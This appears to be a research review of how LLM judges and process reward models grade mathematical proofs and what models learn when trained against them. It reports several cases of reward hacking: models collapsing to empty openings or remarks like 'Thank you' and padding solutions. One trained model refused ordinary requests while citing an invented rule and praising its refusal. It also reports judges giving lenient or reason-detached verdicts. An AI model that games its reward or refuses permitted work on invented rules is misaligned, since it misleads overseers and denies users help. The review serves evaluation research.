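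GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs in the researchers' error analysis. Of these, 74 contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and 25 had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument. The model also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly all because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. Under the stricter rules of Hard2Verify, some of those objections might have been right.

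Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which an earlier verifier had given inconsistent verdicts and removed those that were easy to judge, so the rates in the table don't describe ordinary proofs. This selection may partly explain why gpt-oss-120B rejected only 38.7% of their invalid proofs but flagged 80% of the flawed solutions in Hard2Verify.

Judges appear to do better when an older model wrote the proofs. *FaithSieve* (2026) tests judges on olympiad-style algebra and number theory proofs written by GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 reached the right verdict on 88.3% of them, and on 72.3% it correctly named the first error or found that there was none.

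### Are strong provers good judges?

Pandit and colleagues noticed that their ranking of judges roughly followed the models' ability to solve very hard problems. They suggest that a judge may need a minimum level of that ability. Kong and colleagues tested the connection more directly by having 11 models write proofs for 31 doctoral-level problems and judge 91 existing proofs of the same problems.

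Better provers rejected more of the invalid proofs (the rank correlation between proving skill and the share rejected was 0.78). They also tended to reject more of the valid ones (the correlation with the share of valid proofs passed was −0.49), so their overall scores were not clearly higher (the correlation with balanced F1 was only 0.21).

This is compatible with the ranking on Hard2Verify. Nearly all the LLM judges on that benchmark accepted most of the correct steps, so their balanced F1 depended almost entirely on how many errors they caught. But skill at proving isn't enough to make a model a good judge. Claude Opus 4.8 was the third-best prover on the 31 problems but ranked seventh at rejecting invalid proofs.

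Pandit and colleagues tested whether checking a proof is easier than writing one. They had the three models that wrote the proofs judge their own solutions, and on most problems each model labeled a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This makes them optimistic that a verifier need not be as capable as the model it checks.

The comparison sets a low bar, however. Let s be the share of steps that are correct, A the share of correct steps that the judge passes, and B the share of wrong steps that it flags. The share of steps it labels correctly is

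v = sA + (1 − s)B

A judge that passes every step has A = 1 and B = 0, so v = s, and it matches the writer without checking anything. GPT-4.1 would also pass this test on Hard2Verify as a whole. With s = 0.58, A = 0.98 and B = 0.14, it labels 63% of steps correctly, which is higher than the 58% of steps the writer got right, but it misses six out of seven wrong steps.

### Judging one's own proofs

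Judges might also be lenient towards their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's errors, so they may have been harder to find. Errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest writer, were the easiest for all three judges to catch.

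*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test, using the six problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Three judges graded several models' proofs against a detailed rubric and could run code. The table shows the percentage of marks each judge gave, next to the final grade after human review.

| Writer of the proofs | After human review | GPT-5.4 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
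|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 74.4 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 66.1 | 58.9 |

Gemini and Claude both gave their own proofs 11 to 12 points too many, and Gemini gave Claude's proofs 19 too many. Claude restored a little under a quarter of the marks human reviewers had deducted, whether the proofs were its own or Gemini's. General leniency therefore explains these results better than self-preference, at least for Claude.

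GPT-5.4's near-perfect agreement with the final grades is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, because those grades were not independent of the judges. The automatic grade was the lowest of the three judges' scores, usually GPT-5.4's, and the human reviewers could read the judges' explanations. For the two geometry problems, the reviewers assumed that the judges had found every relevant issue.

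### Grading against a reference solution

All the judges in Hard2Verify and in the study by Naik and colleagues had to decide for themselves what a correct proof required. But automatic proof graders often receive a reference solution or marking scheme.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports results with and without a reference. Its IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 model-written solutions to 30 problems, which human experts graded from 0 to 7. Without a reference, judges had to sort the solutions into four categories of roughly equal size, from correct to incorrect. OpenAI's o3 did best with 54.0% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 44.3%. Guessing would give about 25%.

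A grader built on the same Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed far better when it had a reference solution and grading guidelines. Across 14 models, its average grades correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But each average covers 30 problems, and if the grader's errors on individual proofs are independent, averaging shrinks the typical error by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. A grader can therefore rank models well while misgrading many individual proofs. Luong and colleagues report that theirs sometimes missed high-level logical errors and was too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions.

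Weaker judges can match stronger ones when they have a reference solution and the decision is simply whether a solution passes. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had judges grade 200 solutions from IMO-GradingBench and counted a score of 6 or 7 as a pass. gpt-oss-120B agreed with the human verdicts on 87.5% of solutions, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge that failed every solution would have agreed on 71.5%. The differences between the three models are within the margin of error, and gpt-oss-120B cost about a hundredth as much as Claude.

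Grayzel suggests that a judge has less to work out for itself when it has a reference. That would explain why open models lag behind without one, as Naik and colleagues found. It also means that a judge could agree well with human grades without checking each step, partly by comparing the proof with the reference.

Even a cautious combination of judges passes some bad proofs. Grayzel tested a rule on all 1,000 solutions that passed a solution only if three open judges all passed it. Human graders had failed about one in seven of the solutions that the rule passed. The published figures imply that the rule passed only about 7% of all the failed solutions, but there were twice as many failed solutions as good ones.

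Partial credit is harder to judge than a pass or fail. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) improved agreement with human grades by having models derive a marking scheme for each problem from reference solutions. But a marking scheme doesn't close the gap with experts. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (October 2026) tested judges on 48 solutions to USAMO 2025 problems with errors planted by people.

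The paper measured agreement on grades from 0 to 7 with a version of κ that penalizes large disagreements most. With the reference solution and marking scheme, every model in the main comparison scored below 0.70, and without them the best score was 0.53. Agreement between two human experts was 0.76. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many on average, even with full information. Because the planted errors were in copies of the reference solution, a judge could have found many of them by comparing the two texts. The low scores may therefore reflect difficulty in deciding how many marks to deduct for an error as well as in finding it.

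### How far the evidence reaches

Expert grades are expensive, but collections of them are growing. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) contains more than 5,000 proofs with human verdicts, enough to train a small judge that matched Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barkallah and colleagues have collected 100 research papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. These errors are natural too, but people made them, so they may differ from those in language models' proofs.

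The newest judges in the results above are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the error rates may not apply to the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. Newer models do seem better at recognizing when their own attempts have failed. Dekoninck and colleagues asked models to prove false statements from recent research. In March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved them. On a harder set from August, GPT-6 Astra claimed no proofs in 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it couldn't prove it in the other 91. Not claiming a false proof is a related skill, but it doesn't show how often the model would find an error in another strong model's finished proof.

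## What do models learn when they are trained to please such an evaluator?

A blind spot in an evaluator may do little harm on a benchmark if models rarely write responses that exploit it, but training changes how often they do. Suppose a model uses an overrated pattern in one response out of 1,000. In a best-of-16 test, the pattern would appear in at least one of the 16 responses for about 1.6% of questions. But if each training update doubled the pattern's odds, it would appear in about half of all responses after ten updates.

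Some training methods also give rare successes extra weight. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which several of the experiments below use, the model writes a group of responses to each question, and the method compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive advantage makes a response more likely in future. If 8 of 16 responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each successful response has an advantage of 1. If only one response earns the reward, its advantage is 3.9. An exploit therefore has more effect on hard problems, where few real attempts earn a reward.

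### Judges that look alike until training

An evaluator's test score is a poor guide to how reliable it will be when models are trained against it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026) trained small Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores that a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave to responses to general requests. They then trained other models against the small judges and used gpt-oss-120b to check whether the responses had improved. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement.

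| Small judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate verdict | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, immediate verdict, with a rubric | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasons first | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasons first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasons first, never saw gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |

The 14B judge with a rubric agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than the 8B reasoning judge did, but the models trained against the 14B judge got worse. The small judges gave nearly all the trained models scores close to the maximum.

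Even the rising scores were misleading. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained against the 4B reasoning judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. All 100 responses the researchers inspected followed this pattern. On a separate creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 chose the Llama model's responses over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The study used general requests, so it doesn't test whether judges check reasoning steps.

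### Training against two process reward models

In a similar experiment with mathematics, *Reward Under Attack* used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2024 AIME problems, with a PRM's score as the only reward. One run used the last step's score from a 1.5B Skywork PRM, and the other used the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

Training with the Skywork PRM raised the reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME stayed near zero, peaking at 3% to 4%, or about one of the 30 problems. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model then wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." LLM judges have also rewarded similar empty openings.

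The researchers conclude that PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. The Skywork run supports this better than the Qwen run does. The Skywork PRM is supposed to estimate the chance of success, so it failed at its task when it gave scores above 0.8 to solutions that were almost always wrong. The Qwen PRM is supposed to find wrong steps, and the opening sentence doesn't contain one. A perfect step verifier would have passed that sentence too, so the collapse mainly shows that the absence of errors is a bad reward when a model can avoid errors by not attempting the problem.

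The AIME runs show that the scores rose without any matching improvement, but they can't establish that a PRM is unable to teach a model mathematics. A model this small would probably have struggled with AIME problems under any reward, and the study has no comparison run that rewarded right answers. Small models can learn from easier material. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for right answers to eight mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test set, rose by 32.1 percentage points.

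### How much of the gain came from wording?

The researchers tested what the Skywork PRM was rewarding by having the trained model solve 2025 AIME problems, then rewording its solutions in ways meant to preserve the mathematics. The PRM's average score was 0.246 for the untrained model's solutions, 0.641 for the trained model's, and 0.472 for the reworded versions.

total gain = 0.641 − 0.246 = 0.395

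gain lost through rewording = 0.641 − 0.472 = 0.169

share lost = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

They attribute this 43% to style and the other 57% to content. "Content" is too favorable a label for the 57%, because the model had hardly become better at reaching right answers. The 57% may come from other superficial features that rewording leaves unchanged, such as the number of steps or the layout of a solution.

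The calculation also assumes that rewording removes only style. This is supported by the finding that rewording ordinary solutions lowered the scores of the larger, 7B Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average, so a drop of 0.169 is unusual. But rewording a muddled step more clearly can also expose a mistake, so some of the drop may be due to content.

The experiment also lacks a control, because the researchers did not reword the untrained model's solutions. If rewording had lowered those solutions' scores by 0.02 too, wording would account for 0.149 of the gain, or 38%. The 43% is therefore a rough estimate for one small PRM and one trained model. It doesn't mean that 43% of a typical PRM score reflects style.

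### How the scoring rule changes what pays

The rule that combines step scores affects what a model learns, even if every step score is reasonable. The table shows invented scores from a PRM that looks for errors.

| Response | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence only | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Correct solution | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.95 | 3.65 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
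| Correct solution with four true remarks added | The same, plus four scores of 0.95 | 7.45 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

None of the four rules scores the plain correct solution highest. The sum gives the highest score to a padded solution, and the other three give it to the opening sentence alone. With the minimum, a longer response can never score higher than its first line alone, because adding a step can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

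A PRM that predicts success should score the opening sentence lower on a hard problem, because most attempts that start with it will fail. This may be why the Skywork run produced elaborate wrong solutions instead of a single sentence. But the two runs used different PRMs as well as different rules, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

Reinforcement learning also has to divide credit among the steps of a response. The usual method credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, sometimes with a discount for later ones. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with a minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, and later steps receive zero. The next table applies both methods to a flawed solution, using a PRM that gives bad steps negative scores.

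| Step | PRM score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Outline a plan | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Make a wrong calculation | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| State the answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards gives positive credit for restating the problem, even when the solution fails. A model can earn even more by adding safe preliminary steps and never calculating anything. Cheng and colleagues saw a model learn to do this in training, writing preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. If the minimum step reward is used instead, the steps leading up to an error are penalized along with it.

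Both methods used a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by step 80. Minimum-based credit worked much better. The table shows average accuracy in percent for three models, each trained on about 8,000 MATH problems.

| Model | Before training | PRM only | Answer checks only | PRM, with answer checks on a tenth of problems |
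|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

PRM rewards alone did about as well as answer checks, and reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps. Combining the two worked best with all three models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though, nearly all of the combination's five-point average lead over answer checks comes from one small benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the lead averages 0.6 points.

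These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they leave out what happened later. At step 270 of the PRM-only run, the reward rose while accuracy fell sharply, and the model began to return empty responses or remarks such as "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every PRM-only run. They explain that the PRM scores each step without information about what follows, so a harmless line gets a high score even when it is the whole response.

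Minimum-based credit therefore delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The run may have lasted longer than the one with the Qwen PRM in *Reward Under Attack* because real attempts at MATH problems often score well, so the model has less to gain from an empty response.

Checking answers on a tenth of the problems kept the main run stable, but such checks are not a complete safeguard. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, some long, repetitive responses passed the check because they ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates after these responses appeared.

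### Process rewards that improved training

Another approach ties the step rewards to the final answer. The PRM that Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) present in *Linking Process to Outcome* estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The reward for step t is

rₜ = log(1 − h(t))

The probability of reaching the right answer is the product of the terms 1 − h(t), so the rewards add up to the logarithm of that probability. For example, if h(1) = 0.1 and h(2) = 0.2, the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. No reward can be greater than zero, so padding can't raise the total.

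In the training runs, rewards from earlier kinds of process reward model (PRM) rose while accuracy fell. The new PRM avoided this, and training with it gave about the same accuracy as training with answer checks. The formula doesn't fully explain this success, because an opening sentence with no error would also earn close to the maximum reward, which is zero. The formula also doesn't target step validity, so an invalid step that still leads to the right answer, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64, should receive almost no penalty.

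Mang and colleagues used a generative reward model that scores each solution against a rubric written for that problem and penalizes unsound reasoning. Their main measure is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 solutions has both a correct answer and sound reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a Qwen3-4B model rewarded for correct answers reached 26.7%, while one trained with the rubric scores reached 62.6%.

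Part of this improvement comes from solving more problems, since the share with any right answer, however reached, rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. The reasoning also improved. "Miracle steps", in which a solution jumps to a correct result without deriving it, became 71% less common. This is good evidence that rewarding the reasoning process can improve the reasoning, at least when the evaluator has a detailed rubric for each problem.

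A rubric score for the whole solution still treats all its steps alike. The method in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead matches each rubric item to the step it concerns and rewards the steps separately.

### Rewarding only the answer

The main alternative is to check the final answer and ignore the steps. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, using fixed rules that rewarded right answers and a required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*).

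The company also tried PRMs and gives three reasons for abandoning them. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned PRM is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process. The company adds that its failure doesn't prove PRMs can't work.

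The PRM-only runs by Cheng and colleagues support the concern about reward hacking, but their combined runs show that a PRM can still be useful alongside answer checks. Answer checks by a language model can also fail. Zhao and colleagues used an LLM to compare short answers with a reference in the run that collapsed into empty openings, although DeepSeek-AI considers that kind of judge a robust source of reward.

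Even a perfect answer check doesn't reward good reasoning. Mang and colleagues made a model trained on answer checks respond without reasoning. The right answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems on which it had written miracle steps, and for 63% of those on which its solutions were unsound in other ways. The researchers suspect the model had memorized many of these answers, so it didn't need a sound derivation to earn the reward.

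Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how answer-only training affects written reasoning. Their first measure, causal importance, tests whether the model's answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token k, made the model answer at once, and recorded pₖ, the probability of its original answer. With p_T as the probability after all T tokens,

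causal importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are equal. A model that is 90% sure of its answer before it starts to reason, and stays that sure throughout, has a causal importance of zero.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is clear enough to determine an answer by itself. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the reasoning and had GPT-4o-mini predict it twice, once with the question and once without. Sufficiency is 1 if the two predictions match and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

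Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, mostly logic and algorithm puzzles. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On one task involving a series of matrix operations, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On a geometry task, the model learned to write out more of its calculations, and both measures rose.

For tasks where both measures ended low, the researchers also trained a model to answer immediately. It did about as well, so the reasoning had contributed little. On the other tasks, training with reasoning led to accuracy 18 percentage points higher on average.

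The results support the title's claim that answer rewards don't guarantee good reasoning. They don't show that answer rewards usually make reasoning worse, because each measure fell on fewer than half of the tasks. Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. A model could know the answer in advance and then write a valid derivation, which would have low causal importance.

The decline could also be prevented. On eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 examples of o3-mini's reasoning. After the same answer-only training, causal importance reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency reached about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning, with no clear loss of accuracy.

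Poor reasoning may also limit what a model learns from rewards for correct answers. When Rahman and colleagues trained models on only eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward after 55 training steps but gained just 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. The Llama model often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests that it was memorizing the problems.

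Across the models tested, how well a model's steps supported its answer before training predicted whether it would improve on new problems, but the variety of its responses did not. First training a Llama base model on written-out reasoning helped it improve on new problems, while first training it on final solutions to the same problems did not.

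## What makes an evaluator check steps more reliably?

Developers can train an evaluator to reject a known trick, as Zhao and colleagues did with Master-RM, but a new trick may still work. Other remedies change how the evaluator reaches its score, for example by limiting what it reads or making it write out a check before its verdict. If a problem has a formal version, a program can check the steps instead.

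### Hiding the later steps

A judge that reads a whole solution sees the ending before it rates the first step, and a plausible ending can make an early mistake look harmless. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with CaSE (causal stepwise evaluation), in which the judge rates step k using only the question and the first k steps. The judge decides whether the step is correct, relevant to the question, and coherent, which here means that it follows logically from the earlier steps.

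The test set has 100 solutions to GSM8K problems and 100 to MATH problems, half of them flawed. Experts in mathematics education labeled each step for relevance and coherence, and the correctness labels came from earlier datasets. The table compares judges that read the whole MATH solution with judges that used CaSE. Each score is the average of the F1 for good steps and the F1 for bad steps, in percent.

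| Judge | Correctness, whole solution | Correctness, CaSE | Coherence, whole solution | Coherence, CaSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 37.9 | 67.9 | 47.1 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.2 | 65.7 | 57.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6 | 73.6 | 61.9 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.7 | 80.2 | 70.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3 | 80.6 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.1 | 82.6 | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 69.6 |

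CaSE, which hides the later steps from the judge, helped small judges a lot but strong ones only a little. On coherence, the property closest to step validity, GPT-4o gained a tenth of a point. The small judges may have improved because they had less text to read, rather than because CaSE removed hindsight.

Hiding later steps, as CaSE does, also can't make a judge check the step it is rating. PRMs have always scored each step without seeing the later ones, and several still miss most errors. Hiding them can even remove a useful clue, since a later step sometimes contradicts the mistake.

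### Training verifiers to write out their checks

Most PRMs score a step immediately, but a generative verifier first writes an analysis of the step, in which it can redo a calculation or look for a counterexample.

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier of this kind, ThinkPRM, on little data. They had the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K, and kept 1,000 checks whose verdict on every step matched the human label, covering about 8,000 step labels. A 14B model fine-tuned on these checks was better at finding errors in ProcessBench than a conventional PRM trained from the same base model on about 712,000 labels.

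Requiring the verdict on every step to match its label is a strict filter, because eight random verdicts would all match only once in 256 tries on average, while a single random verdict on the whole solution would match half the time. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered checks by the final verdict alone, they kept 128,000 instead of 65,000, almost twice as many, but the resulting verifier was clearly worse at guiding a search for solutions.

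Some of the problems that fine-tuning fixed had little to do with judgment. Before it, the models often repeated themselves endlessly, tried to solve the problem from scratch, or gave no readable verdict. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained over 70 F1 points, probably in large part because it started finishing its checks. After ThinkPRM marks a step wrong, it is also more likely to mark the next ones wrong, even if they are sound. A model that scores steps immediately may not share this weakness.

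In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained their judge with reinforcement learning. The judge receives the question, the earlier reasoning and one new chunk of the solution, then writes an analysis and gives a verdict. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the chunk's label. The table shows balanced F1 on ProcessBench for judges of two sizes.

| Judge | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
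| Immediate verdict, ordinary fine-tuning | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Immediate verdict, reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Written analysis, reinforcement learning | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Writing an analysis added 12.6 points for the 7B judge but only 1.9 for the 1.5B one, so it seems to help only a model that can already reason about the step. The benefit also depended on balanced training labels. When 56.5% of them were positive instead of 50%, the 7B judge learned to pass too many steps and its score fell back to 47.9.

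With another labeling rule, the 7B judge scored 61.9, higher than the 56.5 of a PRM trained on human labels but well below the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

StepWiser doesn't solve the problem with Monte Carlo labels, however, because its labels still measure prospects. A language model writes 16 continuations from before the chunk and 16 from after it. Under the rule used for the table, the label is positive if

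success rate after the chunk / success rate before it > 0.8

Suppose 12 of 16 continuations succeed when started before the line "16/64 = 1/4, cancelling the 6s", and all 16 succeed when started after it. The ratio is 1.33, so the line gets a positive label. The judge is prompted to look for explicit errors, but training would penalize it for reporting the invalid cancellation.

Judges again differ much less in final-answer accuracy than in how well they check steps. Xiong and colleagues had a 7B model rewrite any chunk that the judge rejected, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 73.3% to 79.0%. Its accuracy still rose to 76.7% with the immediate-verdict judge that scored only 35.7 on ProcessBench.

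*GenPRM* (2025) has its verifier check each step with both written analysis and code before judging it. The code should catch a wrong calculation even when later lines repeat the wrong number, but it can't establish that the calculation was the right one to do.

### Grading the criticism as well as the verdict

A verifier can reach the right verdict on a flawed proof by describing a flaw that isn't there. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that their own training method allowed this. Their verifier lists the issues in a proof and gives it a score s′ of 0 for a fatal flaw, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, or 1 for a complete proof. If s is the experts' score, the original reward was

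reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

A verifier that gave a fatally flawed proof a 0 earned the full reward, whatever reason it gave. The researchers therefore had experts rate the verifier's criticisms and trained a "meta-verifier" on the ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported issues exist and justify the score, and returns a quality rating m from 0 to 1. The new reward is

reward = (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

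The verifier's average quality rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced both these ratings and the reward, so the verifier may have partly learned to write what the meta-verifier accepts.

The meta-verifier can dismiss a flaw that the verifier invented, but its task doesn't include finding flaws that the verifier missed. To catch those, Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyze each new proof several times in the last two rounds of training. A proof received the top label if no analysis contained a legitimate issue. These automatic labels replaced human labels entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert judgment.

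Repeated checking works well unless the verifier rarely or never notices the error. In its most intensive search, the system accepts a proof after 64 readings without an objection. If the verifier has a 5% chance of catching an error on each independent reading, it misses the error in all 64 only 4% of the time. If that chance is 1%, it misses the error in all 64 readings 53% of the time.

The strongest evidence for the method comes from human grading of the proofs. A model trained with this verifier as its reward solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition. So training against an evaluator doesn't have to produce empty openings or padded solutions. These results don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed, because the system also used a lot of computation to revise its proofs.

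Kong and colleagues used a similar design in 2026. Their reward compares the verifier's explanation with an expert's analysis of the same proof. The finished system accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate readings. It reached an F1 of 82.1 on a held-out set, well above GPT-5.5's score. Because the system combines a new reward with repeated readings, its score doesn't measure the effect of either one alone.

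### Does the written check decide the verdict?

Written analysis makes an evaluator more trustworthy only if the verdict depends on that analysis. A model could instead base its verdict on surface cues and then generate reasons to support it.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges choose the better of two responses for the reasons human experts gave. Another model matched each judge's reasons to the experts' list one to one. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' only about half as well.

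In one example, a user asked for advertisements within a 100-character limit. o3 and o3-mini both picked the right response. o3 compared the advertisements with the limit, while o3-mini credited the response for having "Under 100 Characters" in a heading.

Even the best judges matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. The judges' other reasons may still be valid, because two careful people can prefer the same response on different grounds. The change during training is more informative because the list of expert reasons stayed the same. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a Qwen3 judge only for right choices, its match with the experts' reasons fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

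Their remedy multiplies the reward for the right choice by a reward for the reasons, which depends on how many expert reasons the judge finds and how high it lists them. If there are four expert reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the reward for reasons is

(1/1 + 2/3) / 4 ≈ 0.42

This raised the match to 37%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The improvement barely carried over to creative writing, where the match was 24% before training and 25% after. On the mathematics parts of two benchmarks, the combined reward helped a 14B judge but not a 30B one.

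The researchers also tried rewarding the judge only for its reasons, and it began to give verdicts that conflicted with them. So a judge can write good reasons and still give a verdict that doesn't follow from them.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models frequently chose the better of two responses but wrote a flawed critique, whereas they very rarely reached a right answer to a MATH-500 problem through invalid reasoning. Guessing may explain the difference, since a guess between two options is right half the time but a guessed number is almost always wrong. Deciding whether a step is valid is also a choice between two options, so lucky guesses can raise the accuracy of step verdicts and make an evaluator seem to check steps more reliably than it does.

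In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether judges' reasons change when only an irrelevant label changes. Five open judges, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared two summaries of a document. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so neither deserved to win. Labels, some of them false, attributed each summary to a language model or an older kind of summarizer.

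With a standard prompt, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts when the researchers replaced false labels with true ones. The explanations also shifted when the verdict stayed the same. For two of the judges, between a quarter and two-fifths of these explanations used language that fitted the label.

The paper also reports how much the explanations changed overall, but those figures are hard to believe. It defines the distance between two explanations as (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the similarity of their numerical representations, and reports distances of 0.75 to 0.81. A distance of 0.78 would mean a similarity of −0.56, but two explanations of the same comparison should have a clearly positive similarity.

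Tapwal and colleagues' remedy is to have the judge write notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, before scoring. The judge can't edit the notes afterwards and must base its scores only on them. With this method, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed when the labels did. Telling the judge to consider the same criteria without locking its notes made no difference to how often verdicts changed, and it made the judges more sensitive to padding and confident wording.

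Some of this stability may come from ties. With fixed notes and no labels, the judges rated 82% to 94% of the pairs equal. A tie is the right answer for paraphrases, but a judge that nearly always returns one would also look stable, and these pairs can't be used to tell whether it would still recognize a better summary. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries, so the method remains untried on reasoning steps. A more direct test for a step verifier would be to alter its written check, for example by replacing a correct recalculation with a wrong one, and see whether the verdict changes to match.

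### Correcting the score

Some remedies adjust the evaluator's score without changing how it processes a solution. The simple corrections in EST-PRM detected only a minority of edited solutions, but two newer methods are more elaborate.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, try to make scores mean what they say. A score is calibrated if, among all responses that receive 0.8, about 80% are correct. Their evaluator, built on Qwen3.8-27B, gives a probability to each answer to a question such as "is the final answer correct?" It averages the results over different orders of the options, then corrects the probability p with two constants, a and b, fitted to 1,024 labeled responses:

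r = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

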